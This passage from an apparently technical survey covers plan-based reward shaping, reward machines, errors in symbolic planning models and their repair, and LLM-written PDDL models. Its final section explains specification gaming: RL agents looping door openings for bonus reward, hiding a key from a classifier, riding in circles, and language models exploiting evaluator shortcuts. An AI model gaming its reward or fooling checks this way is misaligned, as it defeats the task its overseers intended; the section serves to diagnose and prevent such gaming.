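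The machine for a partial-order plan has one state for each set of actions that the agent may have completed. It starts with the empty set and adds an action when that action's result occurs, provided the plan allows the action next. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the set contains every action. Four actions have 16 subsets, but the constraints leave only nine reachable.

Illanes and colleagues let the agent's meta-controller choose only options that would advance the machine. At the start of the delivery task, it can choose to fetch the coffee or the mail, but not to go to the office. It learns from experience which item to fetch first from each starting position.

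The table shows their 2019 results in two grid worlds, measured by how many more steps a typical solution took than the best one found. All the methods used the same pretrained options.

| Environment and amount of training | Partial-order plan, limited options | Sequential plan | Machine used only as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 10,000 | 3 | 6 | over 12 |
| Minecraft-like world, 100,000 | 3 | 12 | at least 35, often no solution |

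An agent that chose freely among the options needed over three times as much training to match the partial-order method in the office, and almost five times as much in the Minecraft-like world. These ratios are more reliable than the absolute amounts, because the paper measures training in steps on its graphs and in episodes in its text. In a continuous farm environment, the limited agent found a shorter solution than the free one in 86.7% of 8,000 comparisons, but its solutions were still on average more than 30 steps longer than the best ones.

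In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) also trained the options from scratch and carried them over from one task to the next. In the last of four office tasks, the agent with a partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to find a solution within about 10 steps of the optimum. An agent free to choose among the options needed at least 1,800,000 training steps for a similar result, but eventually came within 5 steps of the optimum. Plain Q-learning found the optimal solution after 3,850,000 training steps.

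The final results match a theorem in the same paper. If the options do what the symbolic model predicts and a plan exists, the best available policy stays the same or gets worse with each added restriction, first to the options, then to a partial-order plan, and then to a sequential plan. This is because each restriction removes some policies and adds none. The agent learns faster with fewer policies to search, but the best one may be among those removed.

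An appendix to the 2020 paper also tests the plan-step potential of Grzes and Kudenko. It had no noticeable effect in the office and a limited one in the Minecraft-like world. Completing a plan step raised the potential by 1, while every movement carried a penalty of 1 and every failed movement a penalty of 10, so the shaping may have been too small to matter. The results therefore do not rule out that a well-scaled potential would have been more effective.

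### Allowing every plan

Even a partial-order plan commits the agent to one set of actions. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by building the machine from all partial-order plans for the goal. In the paper's example, an agent has to make a bridge. It can combine wood and iron in a factory to make an iron bridge, or wood and grass in a toolshed to make a rope bridge. Making a bridge uses up the materials.

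The construction has five steps:

1. Find every partial-order plan. The program starts from the goal and tries each action that could supply a missing fact, then does the same for the preconditions of that action. It adds an ordering constraint wherever one action could destroy a fact that another needs. The bridge task has two such plans, one for each type of bridge.
2. List every sequence of actions that the plans allow. There are four: wood, iron, factory; iron, wood, factory; wood, grass, toolshed; and grass, wood, toolshed.
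3. Execute each sequence in the symbolic model and record the states it passes through. Each distinct unfinished record becomes a machine state. There is one at the start, three after the first action (wood, iron or grass) and four after the second. With a single goal state, the machine has nine states.
4. Add the transitions. When the labelling function reports the effects of an action, the program applies them to the last state in the record. If this satisfies the goal, the machine moves to the goal state. If it gives the beginning of another permitted sequence, the machine moves to that record. Otherwise it stays where it is.
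5. Give a reward of −1 for every environment step and 0 for the step that reaches the goal.

An agent that has collected wood can still choose either bridge, depending on whether iron or grass is closer. The construction keeps "wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood" as separate machine states, although the agent has the same materials and remaining work in both. Merging such pairs would leave seven states and let the agent share what it learns between them. In larger tasks the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so finding them all may be impractical.

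Varricchione and colleagues prove two theorems about the best policies for these machines. First, the best policy for the machine built from all plans earns at least as much reward, from every state, as the best policy for a single partial-order plan. Second, the best policy for a partial-order plan earns at least as much as the best policy for a single sequential plan. The argument is again that the more permissive machine accepts everything the stricter one accepts. The second comparison holds only if the sequential plan is one of the orderings of the partial-order plan, as the proof assumes. Otherwise, a fixed sequence for the rope bridge could beat a flexible plan for the iron bridge when the grass is nearby and the iron is far away.

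By the second theorem, the best policy for the permissive machine is also the best for the original task if the planning domain is adequate for the goal. A domain is adequate if its facts can express the goal and a policy that reaches the goal in the fewest environment steps produces all the labels of some plan, in an order which that plan allows. The result holds because this shortest route takes the machine to its goal state and, since every step has the same penalty, no other route can earn more.

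The spare key beside the door shows how adequacy can fail. If the model has no action for taking it, every plan visits A but the shortest route does not, so even the permissive machine requires the detour. If the designer adds a "take spare key" action, the planner finds a second plan, and the machine accepts both routes. Adequacy is hard to check in advance because the designer has to know something about the shortest route before the agent has found it.

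Varricchione and colleagues tested three crafting tasks. The agent had to make a bridge, collect gold that it could reach only with a bridge, or collect either gold or a gem. Collecting the gem requires an axe. The first two tasks each have two partial-order plans and four sequential plans, and the third has three partial-order plans and seven sequential plans. They generated ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each task and used Q-learning to train one agent per machine and map for 10 million steps.

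Agents with the permissive machine earned the highest median reward in all three tasks, followed by those with a partial-order plan and then those with a sequential plan. But the agents with the permissive machine converged more slowly, especially in the gold-or-gem task. They had more machine states to learn about and more routes to compare.

In one gold-or-gem test, collecting the gem was the quickest solution. The permissive agent and the agent with the gem plan both finished in 60 steps, and the agent with the rope-bridge plan finished in 63. The agent with the iron-bridge plan could not complete the task after 10 million training steps, so an unsuitable plan can lengthen the route or prevent learning.

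The researchers chose maps on which the best plan depended on the starting position, which favours the permissive machine. They also compared it with the median over all single-plan agents rather than with the best single plan for each map. The advantage applies when the designer doesn't know which plan suits the situation, or when no single plan suits every start. A designer who knows a good plan and has little training time may do better with that plan alone. As a compromise for future work, Varricchione and colleagues suggest building the machine from a varied sample of plans.

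### Machines written by language models

More recent methods use a language model to write the machine, so the designer doesn't need a symbolic model or a planner. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a task description and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o wrote the machine, the code for the labelling function and a short description of each machine state. A second model criticized the result over several rounds, and a person could correct it.

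One of the test environments, DoorKey, closely resembles the key-and-door task. A standard DQN agent did better there with the generated machine than without it at every grid size. It also did better than both an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself. In three harder tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, only the agent with the machine made progress, and it solved all three. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, an agent with a machine consistently collected wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same agent without one made almost no progress.

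These results are averages over only three random seeds, but the differences are large, and they show that a language model can write a useful machine for such tasks. None of the agents used a planner's machine, so the results can't be used to compare the two. Creus Castanyer and colleagues add the machine's rewards directly to the environment's reward, so the best policy may change if the model designed the machine poorly.

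The agent also received a numerical representation of each state's description, so it could reuse what it had learned about picking up a blue key when a new reward machine required the same step. When one agent trained on ten tasks at once, it needed both the rewards and these representations to do well.

Parac and Ardon use a language model to write the machine, and they also replace the hand-written labelling function with a vision model that identifies which facts hold. Because the vision model makes mistakes, the program keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming a single one. The reward is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far. The language model also includes physical constraints in the machine, for example that a drawer must be unlocked before it can be open, so a single false detection of an open drawer can't complete the task.

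In a grid world, a manipulation task and a 3D collection task, this method had higher success rates than earlier ways of obtaining rewards from image-reading models. It still needs correct labels for a sample of episodes, which the program compares with the model's answers to estimate the error rates.

### When a machine is better than a potential

The original key-and-door task doesn't need a reward machine. The current facts show how far the robot has got, the environment already rewards the robot at the goal, and a potential leaves the robot free to use the spare key. A machine built from the single plan would require the robot to go to A.

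A reward machine is needed when the reward depends on past events that the current state does not record, as when a robot must visit A before C on an inspection round or patrol endlessly between them. A potential can use this history only if the designer adds it to the agent's state, and a reward machine is a systematic way to add it. The designer can still speed up learning by defining a potential over pairs of environment and machine states.

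A machine is also the better choice when the model is meant to define the task. Suppose a safety rule requires the robot to sign out the key in A, even if a spare hangs beside the door. A potential would let the robot learn to skip that step, because the original reward doesn't depend on it. A machine gives no reward until the robot signs out the key. But the machine is then the only specification of the task, so the robot will exploit any gap between its rewards and what the designer intended. If the order of the steps is only advice, a potential or a permissive machine is safer.

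## What errors in the symbolic model do to learning, and how to repair them

The designer of a symbolic model rarely knows everything about the task. With potential-based shaping, errors in the model don't change the best policy, but they can keep an agent from finding it in the time available. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error and on the signal the designer computes from the model.

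### Kinds of error

| Error | Example in the key-and-door task | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The robot must recharge before it opens the door, but no fact describes the battery | States with the same label differ in how close they are to success |
| Impossible transition | The model has a passage from A to C that does not exist | The signal draws the robot to a wall |
| Missing shortcut | A spare key hangs beside the door, but the model has no action for taking it | The signal favours the longer route |
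| Missing goal condition | The goal contains at-C but leaves out has-key | The robot gets no guidance towards the missing condition |
| Wrong order | In the model, the door opens without a key, and the robot can take the key only afterwards | The robot can't complete the next planned step |
| Ambiguous label | has-key is true for any key, but only one fits | The robot earns shaping reward for taking the wrong key |

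Some of these errors show up in the labels recorded during training. If the robot takes the spare key, has-key becomes true while the robot is in B, and no action in the model produces that change. If the model includes an impossible transition, that planned step never succeeds, although the robot may also fail because it hasn't learned the step yet. A missing fact is harder to notice, because the labels are the same whether the battery is full or empty.

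The facts reported by the labelling function can also be uncertain, for example when a camera has a poor view of the gripper. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles this by keeping a probability for each state of a reward machine and computing the potential from these probabilities. Suppose the potential in A is 1 without the key and 2 with it, and the camera image indicates a 60% chance that the robot has the key. The average potential is 1.6, so the attempted grasp earns 0.99 × 1.6 − 1 ≈ 0.58. If the next image shows an empty gripper, the robot loses about 0.61, so a false detection gives no lasting gain.

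### How little of the model has to be right

Guan and colleagues worked out what a model must get right for their skill-diversity method, which learns several skills for each landmark. They call a model a minimally viable task representation if it meets two conditions:

1. The goal facts are all true together only in states that really are goal states.
2. At least one real sequence of states that reaches the goal respects the order of facts in at least one symbolic plan.

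In a plan, fact f comes before fact g if f is true in some state before the first state where g is true. A real sequence respects this order if f is also true at some point before g first becomes true. Facts that become true in the same step of the plan have no order between them. The robot doesn't have to be able to execute any of the plan's actions.

A model can therefore be quite wrong and still be minimally viable. With the false passage in the table, the planner finds a plan to go to A, take the key and walk straight to C. This plan makes at-A true first, then has-key, then at-C. The robot's real route leads back through B and the unlocked door, but the three facts become true in the same order, so the model qualifies.

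Landmarks are useful here because their order holds in every symbolic plan, including the one that matches a real success, even if nobody knows which plan that is. The false passage avoids the door, so "unlocked" is no longer a landmark. The remaining landmarks are at-A, has-key and at-C, and the robot actually needs all three.

The model with the wrong order fails the second condition because all its plans put `unlocked` before `has-key`, but the real robot needs the key first. A missing goal condition can violate the first condition. If the model's goal is only `at-C` and the robot can drop the key on the way, `at-C` may be true in a state that is not a goal state of the real task.

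Minimal viability ensures that the landmarks are compatible with some successful route, which may be long. For example, a model that omits the spare key meets this condition, although its landmarks send the robot to A. The condition is also hard to check in advance, because it depends on real successes the agent has not yet had. Guan and colleagues give no test that a designer could run on the model alone.

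### A passage that does not exist

A model can be minimally viable and still produce a misleading potential. With the false passage, h⁺ is 1 when the robot is in A with the key, because a single action seems to lead to C. When the robot is in B with the key and the door is locked, h⁺ is 2. With Φ = −h⁺ and γ = 0.99, returning to B earns

0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98,

and waiting in A earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step.

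The best policy is still to return to B. The three actions of the real route earn −0.98, 1.01 and 2, including the goal reward, for a discounted total of 1.98. Waiting in A forever earns 1.00.

An untrained robot's table doesn't yet reflect the later rewards. Suppose the table starts at zero, one movement in ten is random, and there are four directions. After the robot has crossed into B once, the entry for that movement is negative, so it crosses again only when a random movement takes it through the doorway. If it stands in the doorway cell on one step in 25, it crosses about once every 1,000 steps. Once in B, it earns the same 1.01 for walking back to A as for unlocking the door.

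The same false passage affects other signals differently. The table compares the shaping reward for the two choices in A, just after the robot has taken the key. In the last three rows, the potential rises by 1 with each plan step or landmark.

| Signal | Return to B | Wait in A |
|---|---|---|
| −h⁺, correct model | +1.02 | +0.03 |
| −h⁺, model with the false passage | −0.98 | +0.01 |
| Plan steps from the false plan, with 0 for states off the plan | −2 | −0.02 |
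| Plan steps from the false plan, keeping the last potential off the plan | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Landmarks achieved, model with the false passage | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Under Grzes and Kudenko's rule, a state off the plan keeps the last potential, which removes almost all of the penalty for leaving the false plan. The rule can't supply the missing guidance, so the robot gets no shaping reward for unlocking the door. The heuristic rewards unlocking the door, but it first discourages the robot from going to the door.

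In methods that divide the task into stages, the false plan instead creates a long final stage. An option for the final planned step starts in A and ends in C, so the agent would have to learn the whole way back through B, including how to unlock the door, without any reward in between. A reward machine built from the false plan would accept the real route, because that route also reaches A, the key and C in order, but it would treat everything after taking the key as one stage.

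### Faulty plans in the flag maze

In 2008, Grzes and Kudenko tested four faults in their six-flag maze. They again used SARSA, which learns from each step as it happens, and DynaQ, which also replays stored steps.

In the first experiment, the planner didn't know about an open door between rooms E and B. Its plan went from E to B through room C and a hall, so the potential was 6 in room E and 9 in room B. An agent that found the door earned a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 for going through it, compared with 0.93 for the next planned step. The error caused little trouble for either learner, because a potential based on plan steps rewards an agent for skipping steps.

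The opposite fault was much more damaging. SARSA failed when the plan relied on a nonexistent door between rooms E and B. This was probably because the agent had to search room C and a hall, where the potential did not rise, before it could reach room B and earn more reward. DynaQ still found a nearly optimal solution, and did better with the plan potential than with a count of flags or without shaping.

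The researchers then left flag B out of the planner's goal. Only DynaQ with the plan potential did better than the faulty plan. Finally, they merged two halls and used a plan that collected the flags in an inefficient order. Again, only DynaQ did better than the plan, and only when its potential was the sum of the plan steps and the number of flags collected. The first faulty plan would still have collected five flags and the second all six, so an agent could do reasonably well without improving on them.

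Grzes and Kudenko concluded that shaping with a plan still gave the best results overall, although the agents did not always find the optimum. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) later cited the same study as evidence that a faulty plan can be worse than no plan. The two readings are compatible if most of the damage occurred in SARSA with the impossible door.

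These tests also qualify the claim in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that inaccurate labels only reduce the gain in sample efficiency and do not risk a worse policy. A misleading potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but when training stops, the agent may have a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping.

### The disagreement about shaping with incomplete models

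In 2022, Guan and colleagues reported that shaping with a count of landmarks failed on all four of their tasks with incomplete models, while their own skill-diversity method succeeded. In 2023, Müller and colleagues replied that shaping can handle such models equally well if the programmer implements the potential correctly. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit, and must not exceed the goal reward. They imply that the 2022 implementation did not meet these requirements.

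Müller and colleagues compared four learners: plain Q-learning, the skill-diversity method with three skills per landmark, and Q-learning with either a linear or an exponential plan-step potential. The exponential version multiplies the potential by a constant at each plan step, so the agent has the same amount of time to search after every subgoal. They ran each learner ten times on every task for 500,000 environment steps, with at most 2,000 steps per episode. Every five episodes, they tested whether the agent could reach the goal while choosing only 5% of its actions at random.

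The plans contained these faults:

- Mario: the plan uses a ladder that breaks after one use, and it omits a tube and a hidden key.
- Household: the robot needs particular keys for two doors, but the plan accepts any key.
- Over-planned household: the plan has ten additional steps that lead the robot around the first room and end at a key that fits neither door.
- Minecraft: the plan tells the agent to collect four pieces of wood and then make three planks and two sticks, but the agent can carry only one of each item.

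| Task | Plain Q-learning | Skill diversity | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Found the goal reliably | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than plain Q-learning | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster than linear |
| Over-planned household | Did not use the plan | Slightly slower than with the shorter plan | Never succeeded | Highest success rate |
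| Minecraft | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | One run, unreliably, at the end | All ten runs, after 150,000 steps |

In the Minecraft experiment, the agent has to make a series of tools before it can harvest grass, and the episode ends if it falls into a lava lake. No agent can follow the first part of the plan as written. The exponential potential depends on the furthest step reached, so the agent could skip the impossible steps and still earn reward for later ones. It learned to collect more wood when a later tool required it.

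The over-planned household shows why the linear potential failed on long plans. By the time the robot reaches the first useful subgoal, its potential is about 11 plan steps. With γ = 0.99, the robot then has only about eight movements to reach the next subgoal before its recent shaping rewards add up to a loss. It therefore learned to avoid the later subgoals. Removing the useless steps from the plan would also have helped, but a designer may not know which steps are useless.

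Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the potential, because their agents also explored differently. In the 2022 study, the shaped agent explored less after every episode, even if it had never reached the goal. Müller and colleagues reduced each agent's random actions only after a success. With this change, even plain Q-learning solved Mario, which it had failed to do in 2022. The exploration schedule therefore explains at least that failure, and may explain much of the shaped agent's failure too.

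The tasks also differed. The household task had one locked door in 2022 and two in 2023. The agent built a ladder in the earlier Minecraft task and needed a much longer series of tools in the later one. The later plan also did not meet the conditions for which Guan and colleagues designed their method. According to Müller and colleagues, the method failed because no successful route followed the plan's order, so the plan was not minimally viable.

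The 2022 failures are therefore weak evidence against shaping with incomplete models. The 2023 results are good evidence that the exponential potential can handle long plans and impossible orders, at least in small grid worlds with tabular learners. They don't show that it is better than the skill-diversity method on short plans with a correct order. To find out how much the potential affected the 2022 results, someone would have to repeat that study and correct only the potential.

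Shaping can also fail when the symbolic model is not at fault. In a later experiment, Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal value of each state. The agent learned quickly when its value table started at zero, but when the table started at 1 or −1, it had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Checking the initial values and the scale of the potential is much quicker than rewriting a model, so it makes sense to check them first.

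### Correcting the model from experience

A potential can help an agent work around an error, but the error remains in the model. Efthymiadis and colleagues let the agent correct one kind of error itself. In their experiments, the planner believed that the maze contained flags that did not exist. The method has five steps:

1. List the flags in the plan and keep a confidence value for each, based on how often the agent has found it.
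2. After each episode, mark any flag whose confidence is below 0.3.
3. When the agent next enters the room where a marked flag should be, stop learning and search the room. The agent tries every movement in every cell it can reach, and jumps back to a cell with untried movements whenever it gets stuck or leaves the room.
4. If the agent finds the flag, reset its confidence. Otherwise, delete the flag from the model.
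5. Run the planner again and compute the potential from the new plan.

The search in step 3 distinguishes a flag that doesn't exist from one the agent hasn't yet learned to reach. Learning stops during the search so that the agent's random-looking movements don't affect its value estimates. The program also waits a few hundred episodes before the first search, because an inexperienced agent misses real flags too.

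The researchers ran SARSA ten times for 50,000 episodes with one, two and three false flags. Agents that kept the faulty plan performed below the optimum throughout. Agents that could revise it were also below the optimum for a few hundred episodes, but then did as well as agents that had the correct plan from the start. They still needed more steps in total, partly because each move in the search counted as a step. Tests with up to eight false flags gave similar results.

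A similar search could find the false passage in the key-and-door task. Room A has 25 cells, so testing four movements in each takes 100 steps, plus the jumps. If no movement leads to C, the program can delete the passage, and the planner will return the original five-action plan. On the robot's next step, the program must still subtract the old potential, as it must whenever the potential changes during training.

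The method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and one trial per movement is enough only if movements always have the same result. With an awkward gripper, no practical search could try every way of grasping a key, so repeated failure would not prove that the key was impossible to take. Efthymiadis and colleagues tested only false flags and compared their agent only with other shaped agents.

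Deletion can't repair an omission, such as the missing spare key. A program could instead look for label changes that no modelled action explains and add an action for each one. Yao and colleagues' system already builds its symbolic actions from observed label changes. After the robot first takes the spare key, the program could add "take spare key" with the precondition at-B and the effect has-key. The planner would then find a three-action plan, two actions shorter than the original: take the spare key, unlock the door and go to C.

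### Models written and corrected by language models

Language models can now write a complete PDDL model from a description in ordinary language and try to correct a faulty one. For shaping, the important question is how often the resulting PDDL model contains errors the planner does not detect.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the files, checks their syntax, runs a planner and revises the files, with the number of revisions left to the model. A second language model reads the plan and compares it with the original description. The researchers tested the system on 106 problems from four domains and executed each plan in a separate simulator to check whether it worked. The table also includes their adaptations of two earlier systems, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL. All versions used the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

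| System | Invalid files | No plan found | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reader | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder without any feedback | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |

The full system succeeded on 89.6% of the problems, compared with 45.3% and 34.9% for the earlier systems. Without the plan reader, 28 of the 101 plans failed in the simulator, so finding a plan is only weak evidence that the model is right. Many of these errors came from a domain in which a robot moves rings between pegs. The written model often let the robot take a ring from under another, because the description only implied that this was impossible.

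The results depended heavily on the language model. The system solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b and none with Llama 4 Scout. Each problem had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance. A few failures may come from translating the plans for the simulator, since 1.9% of the plans from correct models failed after translation.

A start state can contain the same kind of hidden error. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) lists incomplete or inaccurate start states among the recurring faults, along with files that a planner can solve but that do not match the reference task. If a language model writes "unlocked" instead of "locked" in the start state of the key-and-door task, the planner still finds a plan. In that plan, the robot fetches the key and walks into C without unlocking the door, so a potential based on it would give no reward for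 unlocking the door.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, check each action as the language model writes it, then use feedback from several planners to revise the whole symbolic model. In tests on ten domains with ten problems each, planners solved an average of 95% of the problems with symbolic models written by DeepSeek v4 Flash and 93% with those written by GPT-5-mini. When the same language models wrote the files in a single attempt, planners solved 53% and 71%. Better prompting alone raised these figures to 89% and 86%.

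The written models contained 97% to 99% of the correct preconditions and effects on average, but a few omissions can make a large model fail on most problems. In the bartending domain, Barman, GPT-5-mini's models contained about 92% of the 109 preconditions and effects, leaving out eight or nine, and planners solved only 33% of the problems. The measure of success is also lenient, because a problem counts as solved when the planner finds a plan with the written model. A model with a missing precondition allows more plans than it should, so this measure can miss the kind of error that creates a false passage.

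Repairing an existing model is a separate task. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses 12 domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. A correct repair must make a set of good plans work and a set of bad plans fail at a specified action.

Such tests often allow several repairs. Suppose the key-and-door model has lost the precondition has-key for unlocking the door, and the tests require that the five-action plan works and that unlocking the door at the start fails. Restoring has-key satisfies both tests. Requiring that the key is not in A also satisfies them, in a notation that allows negative preconditions, but the robot could then open the door whenever somebody else had taken the key. A symbolic repair program looks for the smallest set of changes and chooses arbitrarily between these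 two repairs. A language model can use the names of the facts to choose has-key.

The researchers scored the proposed changes against the true ones with F1, which combines the share of proposed changes that are right with the share of needed changes that are found. The language model with the highest F1, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87, and the symbolic program scored 0.49. But GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, while the symbolic program's repairs pass them all by construction. The highest pass rate for any language model was 92%, and that model passed only 6% of the tests in Thoughtful, a card-game domain. The domains are public, so the language models may have seen the correct versions during training.

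Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher therefore suggest having a language model rank the possible repairs while a symbolic program ensures that the chosen repairs pass every test. For plan-based shaping, recorded episodes could supply the tests. A successful episode gives a sequence of facts that the symbolic model must allow. A failed attempt is less reliable evidence, because an untrained agent also fails at things that are possible.

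None of these studies trained a reinforcement learner with the resulting models, so we can't tell from the models' error rates how many environment steps they would save or add. The studies also didn't test the strongest language models available in late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. A designer can reduce the risk by reading the plan, running it in a simulator if there is one, and choosing a potential that doesn't penalize the agent for leaving the plan.

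Even a careful check like this can miss a fact that nobody thought to include, such as the battery charge. The agent can still learn to recharge if its own state includes the charge, because the potential only adds to the reward and leaves all actions available. If the agent's state also lacks the charge, the agent can't tell a full battery from an empty one, and repairing the symbolic model alone won't fix that.

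## When the agent games a reward taken from the model

An error in the symbolic model usually slows the agent's learning. With some rewards taken from a model, the agent instead learns quickly to collect the reward without doing the task. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, and it can happen even when every fact and action in the model is correct.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping causes of reward gaming. Either the reward is flawed, so that unwanted behaviour scores well, or the reward is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. The designer normally has to change the reward in the first case and the environment in the second.

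Exact potential-based shaping leaves the best policies of the original reward unchanged, so it can't make gaming optimal, whatever the model contains. Plain bonuses, rewards for reaching subgoals and reward machines that replace the task reward don't have this protection. Potential-based shaping doesn't fix flaws in the original reward, however.

### A reward for every opening of the door

Suppose the robot can also close the door between B and C, which then locks itself. The new action turns "unlocked" back into "locked". To encourage the robot to open the door, the designer adds a reward of 1 each time "unlocked" becomes true. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stands at the locked door with the key, and opens and closes the door forever, has a return of

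1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3.

Going through to C ends the episode and adds at most 1, so the best policy for this reward never finishes the task.

The same signal becomes a potential if Φ is 1 when the door is unlocked and 0 otherwise. Opening the door then earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and closing it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted by 0.99, and the loop earns a total of 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.

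The table compares several versions of the door reward for a robot that has the key and is at the locked door. The goal reward is always 1.

| Extra reward for unlocking | Open and close forever | Unlock, then go to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1, every time | 50.3 | 1.99 |
| 0.01, every time | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, the first time only | 1 | 1.99 |
| Potential of 1 while unlocked, 0 at the end | 0 | 0.99 |

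A small bonus works here, but how small it must be depends on the discount factor. Once the door is open, the loop is worth bγ/(1 − γ²) for a bonus of b, so finishing is better only if b is below about 0.02. With γ = 0.999, the limit falls to about 0.002.

Giving the bonus only once removes the loop at any discount factor, but it can still change which route is best. In the earlier example with a spare key, the planned route took 40 movements and had a return of 0.68, while the shorter one took 15 and had a return of 0.87. If the robot receives a single bonus of 0.25 for reaching A, and gets there on its tenth movement, the planned route has a return of about 0.90 and becomes the better choice.

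Wiewiora says that shaping with potentials guarantees that no cycle has a net benefit, but negative potentials are an exception. If Φ is −1 while the door is locked and 0 while it is unlocked, each loop from the locked door earns about 0.02 in shaping reward, although an endless series of loops earns no more in total than finishing does.

### Telling gaming from slow learning

A robot that never reaches C may be gaming its reward or may not have learned the task yet. To find out which, the designer can take one successful episode, perhaps one in which a person steers the robot, and compute its discounted return under the training reward. If the failing agent earns a higher return from the same starting state, the reward favours failure, and more training will only strengthen the behaviour.

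In the door example, looping has a return of 48.8 from the start of the task and the five-action plan has a return of 1.93, so the reward is at fault. In the previous section's false-passage example, waiting in A had a lower return (1.00) than the real route (1.98), so the robot was learning slowly, and more exploration or a better potential could help.

The test is more reliable for showing that a reward is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. Even if a successful episode has the higher return, the agent may later find a way of gaming the reward that scores higher still.

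### Routes to gaming

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging measures of performance on the real task separately from the training reward. The two can diverge in several ways when the reward comes from a symbolic model.

| Route | Example | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable subgoal | Opening and closing the door | "Unlocked" becomes true many times per episode | One-time credit, with a record of it in the agent's state, or a potential |
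| Leftover potential | Waiting at the unlocked door until time runs out | The shaping total varies between episodes with the same start | Zero potential wherever an episode ends |
| Fact that checks too little | Any key counts as the key | The robot nearly always gets a key but rarely opens the door | A narrower fact, or several skills for the landmark |
| Fooled classifier | The gripper hides the key from the camera | "Has-key" is true but a weight sensor shows nothing | A second sensor that plays no part in the reward |
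| Missing side effect | The robot rams the door open | The facts look normal but contact forces are high | A penalty in the task reward, or a safeguard in the environment |
| Weak symbolic goal | The goal lists at-C but not has-key | The robot passes the symbolic test but arrives without the key | A separate task reward and a test written before training |

Credit that is given only once depends on history, so the agent's state must include a record of whether it has been given. A potential based on the furthest plan step reached also needs a record in the state. A reward machine's state can serve as the record for one-time credit, as long as the machine has no loop that gives the credit again.

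With exact shaping, the discounted shaping rewards in every episode, successful or not, must add up to minus the starting potential. A different total points to a mistake in the program, such as a nonzero potential at the end of the episode or a mismatched discount factor.

When a fact in the planning model leaves out important differences between states, those states earn the same reward, and the agent learns to reach whichever is easiest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in language models, which find shortcuts among answers that an evaluator treats as equivalent.

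In the household experiment by Guan and colleagues, the skill for has-key fetched the wrong key, which is close to a direct example of gaming a reward taken from a planning model. The skill did exactly what its reward specified, so further practice would only have made it faster at fetching the wrong key.

A classifier's errors can do much more harm once an agent has trained on its output than a test on recorded data suggests. Suppose the classifier for has-key is wrong whenever the gripper covers the key, which happens in one of 500 recorded images, and is right otherwise. Its measured accuracy is 99.8%, but an agent that earns a bonus for has-key can learn to hold the gripper in that position. The designer therefore has to repeat the accuracy test on states that the trained agent visits.

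Guan and colleagues mention learned classifiers as a way to build a labelling function, but they did not test whether agents exploit the classifiers' errors. A false detection brings the agent no lasting gain when the classifier affects only potential-based shaping. But if the classifier also decides whether the robot has reached the goal, its errors affect the task reward, and a potential can't correct them.

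Side effects missing from the model are harder to find because the facts may look right. For a robot holding a small key, ramming the door may be easier than turning the key. If the labelling function reports "unlocked" either way, the reward is the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone that earns a reward for covering users and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. Potential-based shaping would preserve this behaviour if the task reward also ignored the battery.

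A weak goal has the most direct effect when the symbolic model defines the task reward, because any state that satisfies the listed facts counts as success. If the goal is only at-C and the robot moves faster with an empty gripper, the best policy is to unlock the door, drop the key and walk through. A potential computed from the same goal would do less harm if the environment still rewarded the robot only for arriving with the key.

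### The bicycle and the soccer player

One well-known case involved a repeatable reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

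A lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrates the problem with a few positions in a row. Every move gives a reward of −1, and a move towards the goal earns an extra 3. Moving forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the move back earns −4 and the round trip earns −2.

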